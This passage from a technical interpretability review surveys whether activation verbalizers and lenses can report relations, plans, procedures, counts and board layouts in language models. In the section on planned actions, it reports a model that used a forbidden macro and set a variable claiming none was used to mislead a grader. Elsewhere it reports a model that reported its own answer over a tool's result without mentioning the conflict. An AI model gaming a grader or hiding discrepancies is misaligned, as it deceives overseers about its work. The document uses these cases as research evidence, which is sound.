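The relations so far come from the prompt. Models also know relations from training, such as that Miles Davis played the trumpet. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, studied how a model gets from the activation at "Miles Davis" to "trumpet". They approximated all the computation in between with one linear map per relation:

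$$\mathrm{LRE}(s) = \beta W_r s + b_r$$

Here $s$ is the activation at the subject, $W_r$ and $b_r$ are the matrix and offset for relation $r$, and $\beta$ corrects for a tendency to underestimate the size of the change. $W_r$ is the average Jacobian over eight examples of $r$.

The researchers tested 47 relations in GPT-J, an open model from 2021. For 48% of the relations, they found maps that reproduced the model's answers for most subjects. The maps did poorly on others, such as a company's chief executive, even though the researchers tested only facts that the model got right. According to *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (2026), more recent work shows that whether a relation is linear also varies with the model, the layer and the phrasing.

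The J-lens is also an average Jacobian, but it averages over text of every kind. Averaging over unrelated prompts mostly removes the step from Miles Davis to the trumpet that averaging over examples of "plays the instrument" preserves. In the linear cases, the activation contains information about the trumpet, and the map for "plays the instrument" separates it from the other information about Davis.

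This makes known facts a poor test of whether a verbalizer can read relations. A verbalizer that writes "Miles Davis, the trumpet player" may have supplied the instrument from its own knowledge, as with the chief executives that Patchscopes named. Arbitrary relations between invented people avoid this problem.

### Roles inside and outside the J-space

Dawlah and colleagues used sentences of this kind to test whether the J-space contains roles. The sentences paired nouns such as "doctor" and "nurse" and varied both who acted on whom and which noun came first, for example by using the passive. They split each activation into a J-space part, built from 16 J-lens vectors, and a remainder. They then fitted probes to tell whether a noun was the agent (the one who acts) or the patient (the one acted on).

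The table gives the range of accuracy across three open models. Chance is 50%. The first column is for nouns that the probe saw in training, read at the end of the sentence. The second is for a new pair of nouns, read at the noun itself.

| What the probe reads | Familiar nouns | New nouns |
|---|---|---|
| Full activation | 98–99% | 59–64% |
| Remainder | 95–98% | 60–63% |
| Random directions, as many as in the J-space part | 59–64% | 58–71% |
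| J-space part | 57–59% | 51–52% |

The J-space part did worst in both columns, so a token lens is a poor tool for finding roles. The probes with near-perfect scores lost most of their accuracy on new nouns, and at the end of the sentence, accuracy on new nouns fell below chance for every part of the activation. The probes seem to have learned mostly to recognize particular nouns in particular roles, such as "doctor as agent", and much less about what agents have in common. A verbalizer would need to read roles for any pair of nouns.

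The researchers also tried to change roles by pushing activations along a fitted direction. This shifted the answers in two of the three models, but it had no more effect on binding than pushing along the direction for a person who wasn't in the sentence. Little can be concluded from this result, because a simpler check, swapping one noun for another in the J-space, failed in all three models. The edits may have been too weak.

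Removing the ten most active J-space directions at the noun reduced Gemma 3 27B's accuracy on who did what from 99% to 74%, though the model still matched participants to their professions 92% of the time. The other two models showed no damage specific to roles. So the J-space can matter for binding in some models even though a probe can barely read roles from it.

### What is known about verbalizers

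Nobody seems to have published the matching test for verbalizers, which would count how often an Activation Oracle, an NLA or Patchscopes swaps the roles. Dawlah and colleagues suggest a comparison with NLAs as future work. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tests NLAs on hidden knowledge about a text's author, the influence of misleading hints, fabricated results, Taboo words, math and injected concepts, but not on who did what to whom. Bazzani and Mossing also gave an NLA a summary of the activations at earlier positions, which might help with bindings spread over several tokens. The summary clearly helped with only one task, identifying a book's historical period, but none of the tasks was designed to require binding.

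The nearest evidence comes from Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*. They gave several verbalizers the activation at the last token of a short text, up to 64 tokens long, and asked about its details. The questions covered entities, attributes and relations together. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average scores out of 1 were:

| Method | Score on details |
|---|---|
| Patchscopes | 0.04 |
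| *SelfIE* | 0.13 |
| Activation Oracle | 0.47 |
| *LatentQA* | 0.53 |
| Zhao and colleagues' own method | 0.62 |

A swapped role and a wrong date would both count as errors here, so the scores don't show whether roles are easier or harder to report than the average detail. But the best of these methods scores 0.62 on details, so a claim about who did what, read from a single activation, needs checking.

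The training methods may also do little to teach verbalizers to report roles correctly. Zhao and colleagues give part of the reward for reproducing the proper nouns and numbers in the source text. "Ben supervises Anna" would get full marks on this part if the source were "Anna supervises Ben", although other parts of the reward could penalize the mistake.

An NLA's reward has a different weakness. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that reconstruction shows only that a description contains enough information to identify the activation, not that the description is correct. For example, a verbalizer might always write the roles backwards. If the reconstructor learned to read them backwards, the FVE would be as high as for correct descriptions. The warm start on ordinary English makes a consistent reversal unlikely, but occasional swaps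 could persist if roles account for little of the variance.

Editing a description is a better check. In one experiment that Šekrst and Geld discuss, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited a description so that even numbers were penalized instead of rewarded. They used the reconstructor to turn the edit into a change in the model's activations, and the model's choices changed. This shows that the reconstructor can convey a claim about even numbers, but "penalized" is a new word, so the edit also changed the list of concepts. A test of binding would change "Anna supervises Ben" to "Ben supervises Anna" and check whether the model then names a different boss.

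A direct test of reading could reuse the sentences from Dawlah and colleagues and ask the verbalizer who acted on whom. If it named both people but got the roles right only half the time, it would be recovering the concepts without the binding. Passive sentences would reveal whether the verbalizer simply treats the first noun as the agent, and unlikely sentences would reveal whether it relies on stereotypes. Given "The doctor was treated by the lawyer", the model in Dawlah and colleagues' study still gave "doctor" a 27% chance of being the one who treated someone. A verbalizer is also a language model, so it may have the same bias.

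### Naming a contradiction

Gong and colleagues give an example in which a readout does name a relation. They gave Llama 3.1 8B two nearly identical puzzles, one consistent and one contradictory. The model answered "Noor is the youngest" to both. But Concept Lens, which proposes phrases and ranks them against an activation, produced "youngest person" for the consistent puzzle and "contradiction between the statements" for the other.

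This could be very useful to an auditor, since nothing in the answer showed that anything was wrong. Gong and colleagues conclude that the model had detected the contradiction. That is plausible, but the evidence is one pair of puzzles, with no error rate. The wording may also come from the prompt, because Concept Lens uses the prompt to propose its phrases.

The phrase "contradiction between the statements" conveys the type of relation and little more. Suppose a puzzle states that Noor is older than Sam and later that Sam is older than Noor. A full report would identify those two statements and explain that they can't both be true. The phrase would fit equally well if the conflict were about Sam and somebody else. The reader knows the relation but not its participants, whereas "Anna, Ben, supervise" gives the participants without their roles.

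The model may well represent the category separately. Bogdan and Lindsey found that when they changed the copy of Alice's trait at Bob's tokens to the opposite of Bob's trait, the model became more likely to report a conflict in the list. They attribute this to the small networks inside the layers, which they think combine the two traits to compute the conflict. A later activation could then contain "there is a conflict" while the information about who conflicts with whom stays at earlier tokens. In that case, "contradiction between the statements" might fully describe the later activation but omit details that the model represents at the earlier tokens.

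Concept Lens could help settle this because it can make a direction for any phrase. Researchers could write puzzles in which different pairs of statements conflict, then rank phrases such as "the first and third statements conflict" and "the second and third statements conflict" against the same activation. If the correct phrase doesn't consistently rank highest, either the activation contains only the category, or the directions don't capture which statements the phrases mention. Probes for the conflicting pair could help distinguish these explanations.

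## Can a verbalizer report a plan or a procedure?

Suppose a model has to complete "(4 + 17) × 2 + 7 =". A description of its internal state could mention a planned output (it is about to write 49), an intermediate result (it has reached 21), or a method (it got 21 by working out the last digit and the rough size separately).

Planned outputs and intermediate results often have names, so a verbalizer that is good at nouns might report them. A method is harder to report because the model carries it out between one activation and the next. An activation may contain the inputs and result of a step but no record of how the step worked.

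### Planned words

Rhyme is a convenient test of planning because, to rhyme well, a model should choose the last word of a line before writing the rest. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model's second line ended in "a starving rabbit". They used an NLA to describe the activation at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

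The description mentioned a rabbit in all five paragraphs. It also quoted lines that weren't in the poem, and its last paragraph treated "rabbit" as the final word of the text so far. The NLA identified the right word, but a reader without the poem couldn't be sure whether the model was planning to write it or had just read it.

To check that the model was using this information, the researchers edited the description and turned the edit into a change in the activation:

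1. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese".
2. The reconstructor turned both versions of the description into activations, and the researchers took the difference, $\Delta$.
3. They added this difference to the real activation $h$ at the line break, with a strength $\alpha$:

$$h \rightarrow h + \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}$$

At strengths of 0.5 and above, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit" and most often ended it with "mouse" or "house". But the steering worked only about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as one about the hunger "of a mouse in a house of a cat".

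Neither "mouse" nor "house" rhymes with "grab it". A model with a new plan for the couplet would need a word like "habit", so the edit seems to have put a word into the line without giving the model another workable plan. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the edit may simply promote "mouse", because the edited description contains that word.

They also tried replacing the whole activation with the one rebuilt from the edited description. This had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it consistently produced "mouse" in Claude Haiku 3.5. The NLA for Haiku worked on a layer that earlier research had linked to planning, so the weak result in Opus may come partly from using the wrong layer.

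A J-lens example in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* is better evidence of a plan. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night", the model ended its next line with "the coming fight", and the lens already showed "fight" at the start of that line. When the researchers swapped "fight" for "light", the line ended in "morning light". This is only one couplet, but the swap also changed the word before the rhyme, from "coming" to "morning", which a general push toward the word "light" wouldn't obviously do.

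### Planned actions

A plan can also be a choice between actions. Gurnee and colleagues showed a model a history of choices between A and B that ended in A, and told it that the last outcome had made it either happy or sad. They instructed it to consider whether to repeat or switch, then answer with a single character. At the end of the prompt, the J-lens showed "repeat" and "continuation" in the happy version and "switch" and "change" in the sad one. Both options appear in both prompts, so the lens wasn't just copying the text. Swapping these contents between the two versions also reversed the model's choice, from A to B and from B to A.

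These words name the decision but not the rule behind it, which is to repeat a choice that went well and switch after one that went badly. A reader can infer the rule by comparing the two prompts.

An NLA writes sentences, so it can also describe what a plan is for. In one training episode that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe, Claude Mythos Preview had instructions to complete a task without macros (shorthand that expands into longer code). It used one anyway and set a variable called "No_macro_used" to "True". The NLA described this as a trick to mislead a grader. A list of words would convey much less of this plan, which has both a means and an end. However, a verbalizer that could infer the script's contents might guess the motive without finding it in the activation. The paper's causal test used a simpler case, the reward for even numbers.

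### Intermediate results

The sum at the start of this section comes from an experiment on Claude Opus 4.5. Gurnee and colleagues used the J-lens to track three numbers at the last token of the prompt. None of them appeared in roughly the first third of the model. Then 21 reached the top of the ranking, followed by 42 about 8% of the model's depth later, and by 49 only in the final layers. The researchers replaced activations at different depths and found that each number affected the answer at about the depth where the lens showed it.

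The order is also some evidence about the method. A model that multiplied out the brackets would go through 8 and 34 instead of 21. Intermediate results can therefore rule out some procedures, even when the readout names no operation. But they don't show how the model got from 4 and 17 to 21.

Intermediate results can appear even when the model is writing about something else. Gurnee and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 copy a sentence about a painting while it silently worked out 3² − 2. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens output changed from "arithmetic" and "math" to "nine" and then "seven". It showed the topic and the results, but the reader has to infer the squaring and the subtraction.

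A test of Opus 4.6 came closer to an account of how a model reached its answer. The user gave the model an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491 and asked it to use a code tool, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict, despite instructions to report results accurately.

The researchers inferred from the NLA's descriptions at different tokens that the model had worked out 491 in advance and then used this stored answer instead of the tool's. The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers therefore think the model noticed the discrepancy at that point and had not planned to deceive anyone.

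They checked this account with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each sparse autoencoder feature contributes to a particular output. Features for "ends with 91" were active while the model was reading the problem, which confirmed that it had computed the answer early. These features influenced the final answer more than a feature for the tool's "92" did. The model was therefore drawing on both numbers, with more weight on its own, which corrected a detail of the account. The NLA helped identify which numbers and concerns the model represented, and when, but the evidence about how they combined came from the graph.

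Consistent with this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that NLAs currently give no insight into how representations combine across layers or which algorithms a model implements.

Tests of Activation Oracles also tend to focus on contents. In one test from *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), the oracle must recover the numbers in an equation from the equation's activations. Another measures whether a description of the model's reasoning is specific and falsifiable instead of generic. This is worth measuring, but a description of a method can meet both criteria and still be wrong.

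### Operations that have their own vector

In one important case, an activation does contain something like a procedure. Given "hot: cold, big: small, fast:", a model will usually continue with "slow", though the prompt doesn't name the task. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) found in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* that models represent the operation in a compact form that researchers can extract and reuse.

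They looked at attention heads, the units in each layer that bring in information from other positions:

1. They ran the model on many prompts with examples of one task, and averaged each head's output at the last token.
2. They shuffled the answers in the examples so that the prompt no longer showed the task. Then they replaced one head's output with its average from step 1 and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.
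3. They selected the heads with the largest effect across tasks, ten in the case of GPT-J, and added up their average outputs for the task.

The sum is the function vector for task $t$:

$$v_t = \sum_{j \in A} \bar a_j^{\,t}$$

Here $A$ is the set of selected heads and $\bar a_j^{\,t}$ is the average output of head $j$ on that task. Adding the vector to GPT-J's activations on prompts with no examples raised average accuracy over six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5%. In ordinary sentences, after a phrase like "When I think of x, I usually", the antonym vector made the model produce the opposite of x 61% of the time, compared with 0% without it.

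Other researchers developed a closely related idea, task vectors, at about the same time. A task vector is a whole activation from a prompt with examples, rather than a sum of head outputs. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) explains that inserting one can partly reproduce the effect of the examples. It also notes that research on such vectors has focused on tasks that are easy to infer and have single-token answers, so less is known about longer procedures.

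To find out whether function vectors are close to words, Todd and colleagues applied the logit lens to them. They then built new vectors with the same logit lens scores as the originals, either for the top 100 tokens or for all of the roughly 50,000, and tested whether these still triggered the task.

| Task | Top tokens | Accuracy, original vector | Rebuilt from top 100 tokens | Rebuilt from all tokens |
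|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | lesser, counterpart, wrong | 48% | 5% | 40% |
| Capitalize | Vanilla, Copy, Adapter | 71% | 6% | 52% |
| Country to capital | Moscow, Bangkok, Paris | 83% | 58% | 29% |
| English to French | mostly fragments | 45% | 5% | 42% |
| Present to past tense | received, changed, killed | 20% | 4% | 7% |
| Singular to plural | cards, stocks, helmets | 47% | 23% | 27% |

Most of the readable lists show what the answers look like. For example, the plural vector gives plural nouns. Only the antonym list hints at the operation itself. A hundred tokens weren't enough to rebuild most of the vectors. Capital cities are the main exception, probably because a general push toward capitals is enough when the prompt already contains the country. Matching all the tokens often worked much better, but a reader can't use a list of 50,000 scores as a description.

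*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) found even fewer task-related tokens when decoding function vectors into the vocabulary. Nadaf tested 12 tasks in six models, using the average difference between activations with and without examples as the function vector. Even vectors that produced the right answer over 90% of the time decoded to top tokens such as "deo", "aber" and "oman". On average, at most 3.5% of the top 50 tokens were correct answers to the task. The vectors still worked when Nadaf reworded the prompt, so he concludes that they encode an instruction to the rest of the model instead of an answer.

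That is plausible, but some of the evidence is weaker than it looks. Nadaf reports that adding a vector made Llama 3.1 8B give the right capital 88% of the time. Without the vector, the logit lens had the answer in its top ten at most 5.6% of the time at any layer, including the last, and adding the vector raised this only to 7.8%. But at the last layer, the logit lens is simply the model's next-token prediction, so it should show an answer the model is about to give. The scoring may explain the mismatch, because an answer counted as right if it appeared anywhere in up to five generated tokens, while the lens covered only the next one.

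The finding that the top tokens were meaningless doesn't depend on that comparison. But the vectors worked best in early layers, where the logit lens is least reliable, and Nadaf's corrected lens could only rescale and shift each number in the activation. The J-lens might produce more meaningful tokens from these vectors.

Function vectors would be a good test for verbalizers, because they can be far from any token and still have a short description, such as "give the opposite". Nobody appears to have tried this with an Activation Oracle or an NLA. It should be feasible, because the oracles that Karvonen and colleagues trained already accept differences between activations. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) extends the extraction to other kinds of task prompt, but the vectors for this test should come from examples, because written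 instructions often name the operation and a verbalizer might repeat it.

The test should also include different operations that give the same kind of answer. Todd and colleagues used lists such as "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France", where one task is to give the capital of the first country and another is to give the capital of the last. A verbalizer that wrote "capital cities" for both would describe the answers but not the procedure. The vectors seem to contain the difference. Taking the vector for "capital of the first", subtracting "copy the first" and adding "copy the last" gave a vector that produced the capital of the last country 60% of the time, compared with 15% for the vector extracted directly for that task. Similar sums failed on other tasks, including translating the last word into French.

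### How Claude adds, and how it explains its adding

A function vector can specify which operation to perform, but not how the model performs it. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic used attribution graphs to trace how Claude Haiku 3.5 adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimates that the sum is near 92. Another computes the sum's last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9, and the two results together give 95.

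When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools: add the ones, carry the 1, add the tens. They traced the calculation in this longer conversation and found the same pathways as before. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition from explanations in its training text, but learned to add through a separate process that produced a different method.

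However, a model's answer about itself differs from a verbalizer's output. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that a self-explanation is a new computation that starts from an answer already given and may never use the representation behind that answer. A verbalizer at least receives the activation. But it is also a language model trained on many accounts of carrying the 1, so it could give the same wrong explanation when it recognizes a sum.

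The method a model actually uses may also lack a familiar name. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark) found that three mid-sized models represent numbers on a kind of helix. It proposes that the models add by manipulating the helices of the two numbers, a method it calls the "Clock" algorithm. A verbalizer's training text probably contains little that describes addition this way.

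Still, the main obstacle is probably that much of the method is in the model's weights, and the activation contains only what those weights have produced so far. English has words for the method, as in "It estimates the size and works out the last digit separately." Routine operations may also run largely outside the J-space, as line breaking does, which makes them harder for the model itself to report.

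Verbalizers probably name what a computation is about more readily than how it runs. The evidence that they can name the subject is fairly good. The evidence that they are worse at describing the procedure is mostly a lack of tests, plus one well-studied sum that the model explained without a verbalizer. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that models can misdescribe how they calculate, but its experiments show that they can also sometimes report their internal states accurately.

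### Training models to explain what affects their answers

The best counterevidence comes from *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025). Li, Guo and colleagues trained models to answer questions about cause and effect inside a model, and ran the experiments to find the correct answers.

In one task, the target model, Qwen3-8B, completes a sentence such as "Paris is the capital of". The researchers replace some of its activations with those from "Rome is the capital of". A second model, the explainer, receives the replacement activation and predicts whether the answer changes, and to what. In another task, the target answers a multiple-choice question with a hint such as "Hint: A", and the explainer predicts how removing the hint would affect the answer. The explainer was either a trained copy of Qwen3-8B, a trained Llama 3.1 8B, or Qwen3-8B without this training.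 The table shows how often each got the whole prediction right.

| Explainer | Replaced activations | Removed hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64% | 83% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 54% | 58% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5% | 9% |

The 5% makes the improvement on replaced activations look larger than it is. Half of those replacements left the answer unchanged, so an explainer that always predicted the original answer could score close to 50%. Still, the trained Qwen did learn to predict whether a replacement would change the answer. Its F1 score on that prediction, which combines missed changes and false alarms, was 80% averaged over the two outcomes. Always predicting "unchanged" would score about 33%. The trained Qwen also beat the trained Llama on both tasks, which suggests that it benefits from being similar to the model it explains.

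The hint task is especially relevant to auditors because untrained models almost never predict that a hint will change their answer. On this task, training made a model much better at reporting what its answer depends on, which is a fact about how the computation runs and not just what it is about.

These are short answers in a fixed format, and none of them describes an algorithm. An explainer that detects Rome in the replacement activation can predict "Italy" without any information about how the target retrieves countries. But the approach doesn't require anyone to write a correct description of a method, and that requirement is the main reason verbalizers have so little training on methods. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest adding predictions like these to a verbalizer's training.

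Such predictions could partly describe a procedure if researchers asked the right questions. For 36 + 59, they could alter the pathway that computes the last digit without changing the one that estimates the sum. An explainer that predicted a new last digit but a sum of about the same size would have conveyed that Haiku computes the two separately, which Haiku's own explanation left out.

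## Can a verbalizer report spatial layout and quantity?

Quantities and layouts are both hard to put into one word, but layouts need much more text. "About 42 characters" describes a line's length fairly completely, while describing every piece on a game board could take a paragraph.

### How a model represents a count

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first appeared October 2025) studied how Claude Haiku 3.5 decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. In one prompt, the lines were about 50 characters wide, the current line had reached 42, and the next word was "aluminum". The word didn't fit, so the model started a new line. To do this, the model has to track how many characters are already on the line, although it receives only tokens.

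A linear probe predicted the number of characters in a line from early activations with an R² of 0.985, where 1 is perfect. When the researchers averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages lay along a twisting curve rather than a straight line. Six dimensions captured 95% of the variation among them, and in the first three the curve looked like a helix. A linear probe can still work on such a curve, just as you can tell how far someone has climbed a spiral staircase from their height.

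A straight line would have to be very long to keep 150 counts distinguishable, and the model's rescaling of activations removes most differences in length. Giving each count its own dimension would take 150 dimensions. A curve in six dimensions is a compromise between the two, and the model can also rotate it. Haiku represents the width of the previous lines of text on a similar curve, and some attention heads rotate the two curves into alignment when the current line is nearly full.

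*The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (2026) reports a compatible result for models that take images. A probe with a single numeric output predicted counts poorly, especially in later layers, while linear probes with a separate output for each count worked well. One would expect this if those counts also lie on a curve.

To check that Haiku uses the curve, Gurnee and colleagues replaced the average activation for 42 characters with the average for some other count $c$:

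$$h' = h - \mu_{42} + \mu_c$$

Making this change in the six dimensions alone was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

The count is also imprecise. Probes trained to pick out the exact count had a typical error of about 5 characters. Ten learned features represented the count, each active over a range, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65, and the ranges widened for longer lines. A verbalizer that writes "42 characters" may therefore be more exact than the state it describes, and "around 40" could be the better answer.

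### Places, boards and grids

Models also represent locations. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Gurnee and Tegmark found that linear probes could predict latitude and longitude from Llama 2's activations at place names. Famous places are a poor test of a verbalizer, though, because it can recognize "Paris" and supply the coordinates from its own knowledge.

A layout that exists only in the prompt avoids this problem. In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park and colleagues (2024) assigned ordinary words to the points of a grid and gave a model long sequences in which each word was a grid neighbor of the one before. As the sequence got longer, the average activations for the words came to form the same grid. But this grid appears only when one compares the activations of different words, so a verbalizer that reads a single activation might at best report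 where one word is.

Board games give a clearer case of a whole layout in one activation. OthelloGPT, a small model from 2022, learned from the move lists of 20 million Othello games, without the rules or a picture of the board. It predicts legal moves almost perfectly. In 2023, researchers found that linear probes could read the board from its activations if the labels for each square were "current player", "opponent" and "empty" instead of "black", "white" and "empty".

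Three labels for each of 64 squares make 192 directions. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, confirmed that such probes are 99% accurate, then tested whether the 192 directions have a common structure. Their own probe learns one vector $r_s$ for each square and one vector $f_c$ for each label. It turns an activation into a matrix $B$ that records which label goes with which square:

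$$\mathrm{score}(s,c) = r_s^{\top} B f_c$$

This probe was also 99% accurate, with 56,582 parameters instead of 98,304. Its square vectors formed a curved surface that reflected the rows and columns of the board. When Lee and colleagues changed a square's label in $B$ and made the matching change in the model's activations, the model predicted the legal moves for the edited board with almost no errors. So the model uses this layout to choose its moves.

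Reporting such a board is a binding problem, since the verbalizer has to pair each square with its label. All 64 pairs are at least available in one activation, whereas the tags that pair people with countries are spread over several tokens.

OthelloGPT can't describe the board, because its vocabulary consists of moves. A logit lens could list the squares where the next piece might go, but OthelloGPT has no token for "empty" or "opponent". Activation Oracles and NLAs normally start from a copy of the target model, and a copy of OthelloGPT couldn't write a sentence. Testing them on boards would therefore require either a language model that tracks the game or a way to feed OthelloGPT's activations to a language model.

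### How many words does a board need?

A choice among $N$ equally likely possibilities carries $\log_2 N$ bits of information. An Othello square has three possible states, which is about 1.58 bits, so 64 squares need about 101 bits. One token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 16.6 bits, so it can't convey the whole board, but seven tokens could in principle.

The chess board decoders in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) assign each square one of 13 labels: empty, or one of six piece types for either side. The table compares the boards with two simpler states.

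| State | Possibilities | Bits | Fewest tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character count from 1 to 150 | 150 | 7.2 | 1 |
| Place on Earth, to the nearest degree | 64,800 | 16.0 | 1 |
| Othello board | $3^{64}$ | 101.4 | 7 |
| Chess board | $13^{64}$ | 236.8 | 15 |

The figures for the boards are upper bounds. In Othello, the four center squares are never empty, which lowers the total to 99.1 bits, just few enough to fit in six tokens. Many of the remaining boards could never occur in a game.

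A seven-token description would need a code that assigns every board its own sequence of tokens, and no reader would know the code. But plain notation needs only 64 symbols, one per square, so a description of the whole board would fit easily within the few short paragraphs that an NLA writes.

A lens's ranked list of 25 tokens could also carry enough information, about 415 bits, which is four times what the Othello board needs. But the tokens in a readout have only their ordinary meanings, so a list containing "D3", "E4", "empty" and "opponent" doesn't show which square is empty. A verbalizer can state this in free text, so its success would depend on whether it can extract the layout from the activation and whether its training rewards it for doing so.

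Even one token has enough capacity for a count or a location, so if a lens fails to show a count, the reason must be something other than capacity.

### Faces, proteins and silent counting

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* includes readouts from two inputs that aren't ordinary prose, a face drawn with text characters and the amino-acid sequence of a fluorescent protein. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the J-lens showed that the model had recognized the face and identified the protein's function from its sequence. The logit lens gave mostly noise on both. The tuned lens showed what the model was about to write, which was blank space for the face and the next letter of the sequence for the protein.

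These readouts are good evidence that the model recognizes what the characters represent, but they give only a category and not the layout. The word "face" fits drawings with wide or narrow eyes, and a protein's function doesn't specify its amino acid sequence or folded shape. The model may also represent some of these details. A simple test would be to move one eye and check whether a verbalizer's description changes correctly.

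Readouts of quantities can be more specific. In another experiment in the same work, the model was told to silently count the characters in each line. At the end of a 40-character line, the J-lens showed "forty" in the middle layers, along with 39, 41, 43, "fifty" and "thirty". These near misses make sense if neighboring counts have similar activations.

But the readout depended heavily on how the instruction was worded. In Claude Opus 4.5, the share of top-ranked number tokens that matched the true width ranged from 14% to 56% across wordings. The researchers suspect that the task is hard for the model and that some wordings, such as asking for the column number, were unclear. The score also gives no credit for near misses, so it could understate how much of the count the lens recovered. When the model was breaking lines without being asked about their length, the lens showed no numbers.

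### Why are number words hard to find?

Swaps in the J-space worked well for countries but not for number words. To find out why, the researchers measured how strongly each word's direction was present in the model's activations before the swap, using cosine similarity (1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles). Countries had the highest similarity and number words the lowest, and this measure predicted well which swaps would work.

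*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* offers two explanations. The model might compute with small integers outside the J-space, or its working representation of "four" might not align with the token "four".

In the paper's analysis of how Sonnet 4.5 works out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, swapping the J-lens directions for 4 or 17 had essentially no effect on the answer, which suggests that the first addition takes place outside the J-space. The number 2 never appeared in the readout under its own name, but "doubled" did. Swapping "doubled" for "tripled" changed the answer to 70, which is 21 × 3 + 7. So the model seems to have combined the 2 with the multiplication, and someone searching the readout for "two" would have missed it.

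The geometry of number representations is another reason to expect them to align poorly with token directions. If Claude represents small integers on a helix, as the models Kantamneni and Tegmark studied do, "four" would be a point on a curve near "three" and "five", and one token's direction might capture it badly. This problem can't affect all numbers equally, since swapping the intermediate result 42 for 63 changed the answer as expected.

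One could test the two explanations by repeating the number swaps with each number's average activations instead of its J-lens vectors. If a single swap from "four" to "six" changed the answers to several questions about the number, the model would have a shared representation of the number that the lens mislabels. If each question needed its own swap, the model would more likely be using small numbers in separate, specialized computations.

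### Correct counts behind wrong answers

A model can represent a count correctly and still give the wrong number. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026) tested seven models on counting the items in a list. Probes on the last layer recovered the true count 92% to 98% of the time, while the models' answers were right about 30% to 89% of the time. When a model was wrong, the probes were still right in 85% to 96% of cases. The logit lens showed the correct digit gaining probability in the middle layers before later layers overwrote it.

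*Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) found that a probe was more accurate on prompts the model got wrong than on prompts it got right. In middle-to-late layers, the probe's average error was 0.09 to 0.25 on prompts that repeated one token, which the model got wrong, and 0.29 to 0.52 on prompts whose tokens were all different, which it got right. In the models that failed, the wrong answer became fixed 85% to 93% of the way through the network.

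A verbalizer that reads middle layers could therefore be more accurate than the model's own answer. But it would have to turn the count into a number word, and this may be the step that fails. *RepProbe* (2026) tests models on counting repeated actions in videos. It found that a linear probe could read the count from the same final activation that the model uses to produce its answer, yet the answers clustered on a few numbers, whatever the true count was. A verbalizer that starts as a copy of such a model might inherit this bias. Researchers could check whether its answers cluster on the same numbers.

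A verbalizer could also report a number that the model does represent but that answers a different question. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) decoded numbers that DeepSeek V3 computed while it wrote filler dots. In one task, the model had to recall two numbers and add them, and the decoder had to find the two recalled numbers. In one condition, when the decoder's top two guesses included neither recalled number, they included the exact sum 41% of the time and a number within 5 of the sum 73% of the time, so most of these misses were evidently not random.

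This makes error size harder to use as a score. If the right answer is 21 and the verbalizer writes 17, the error of 4 could mean that it read the right quantity imprecisely. But 17 is one of the numbers the model added to get 21 in the sum above, so the verbalizer may instead have read that number accurately.

### Direct tests of verbalizers

Few studies seem to have tested Activation Oracles or NLAs directly on coordinates, grids or magnitudes, and even fewer seem to report the size of the errors. The closest test is in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, where an oracle must report the numbers in an equation. Those numbers are in the text that the activations come from, so an oracle could do well through text inversion. A hidden count or board position would be harder to recover that way because it isn't written in the text.

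Verbalizers also get little training in reporting layout and quantity. None of the training tasks that Karvonen and colleagues used is designed to teach an oracle to report a size or a position. An NLA's reward depends on reconstruction, and a slightly wrong count should lower that reward very little, since 45, for example, lies close to 42 on the curve. Omitting the count may not lower the reward much more if the count makes up only a small part of the activation.

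The line-length task would make a good test, because researchers can calculate the true count at every token. If counts were spread evenly from 1 to 150, always guessing 75 would give a typical error of about 43 characters, compared with 5 for the probe. A verbalizer with an error of 10 would have recovered most of the information. Exact-match scoring would not show this partial success, since even the probe would get the exact count only about 8% of the time if its errors follow a bell curve.

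Text inversion could still explain the answer, because an oracle that recovers the last 20 tokens could count the characters in a short line. To rule this out, researchers could keep the text the same and use the edit from Gurnee and colleagues to change the count in the activation, for example from 42 to 90. If the answer moved to about 90, the verbalizer would be reading the model's count rather than working it out from the text.

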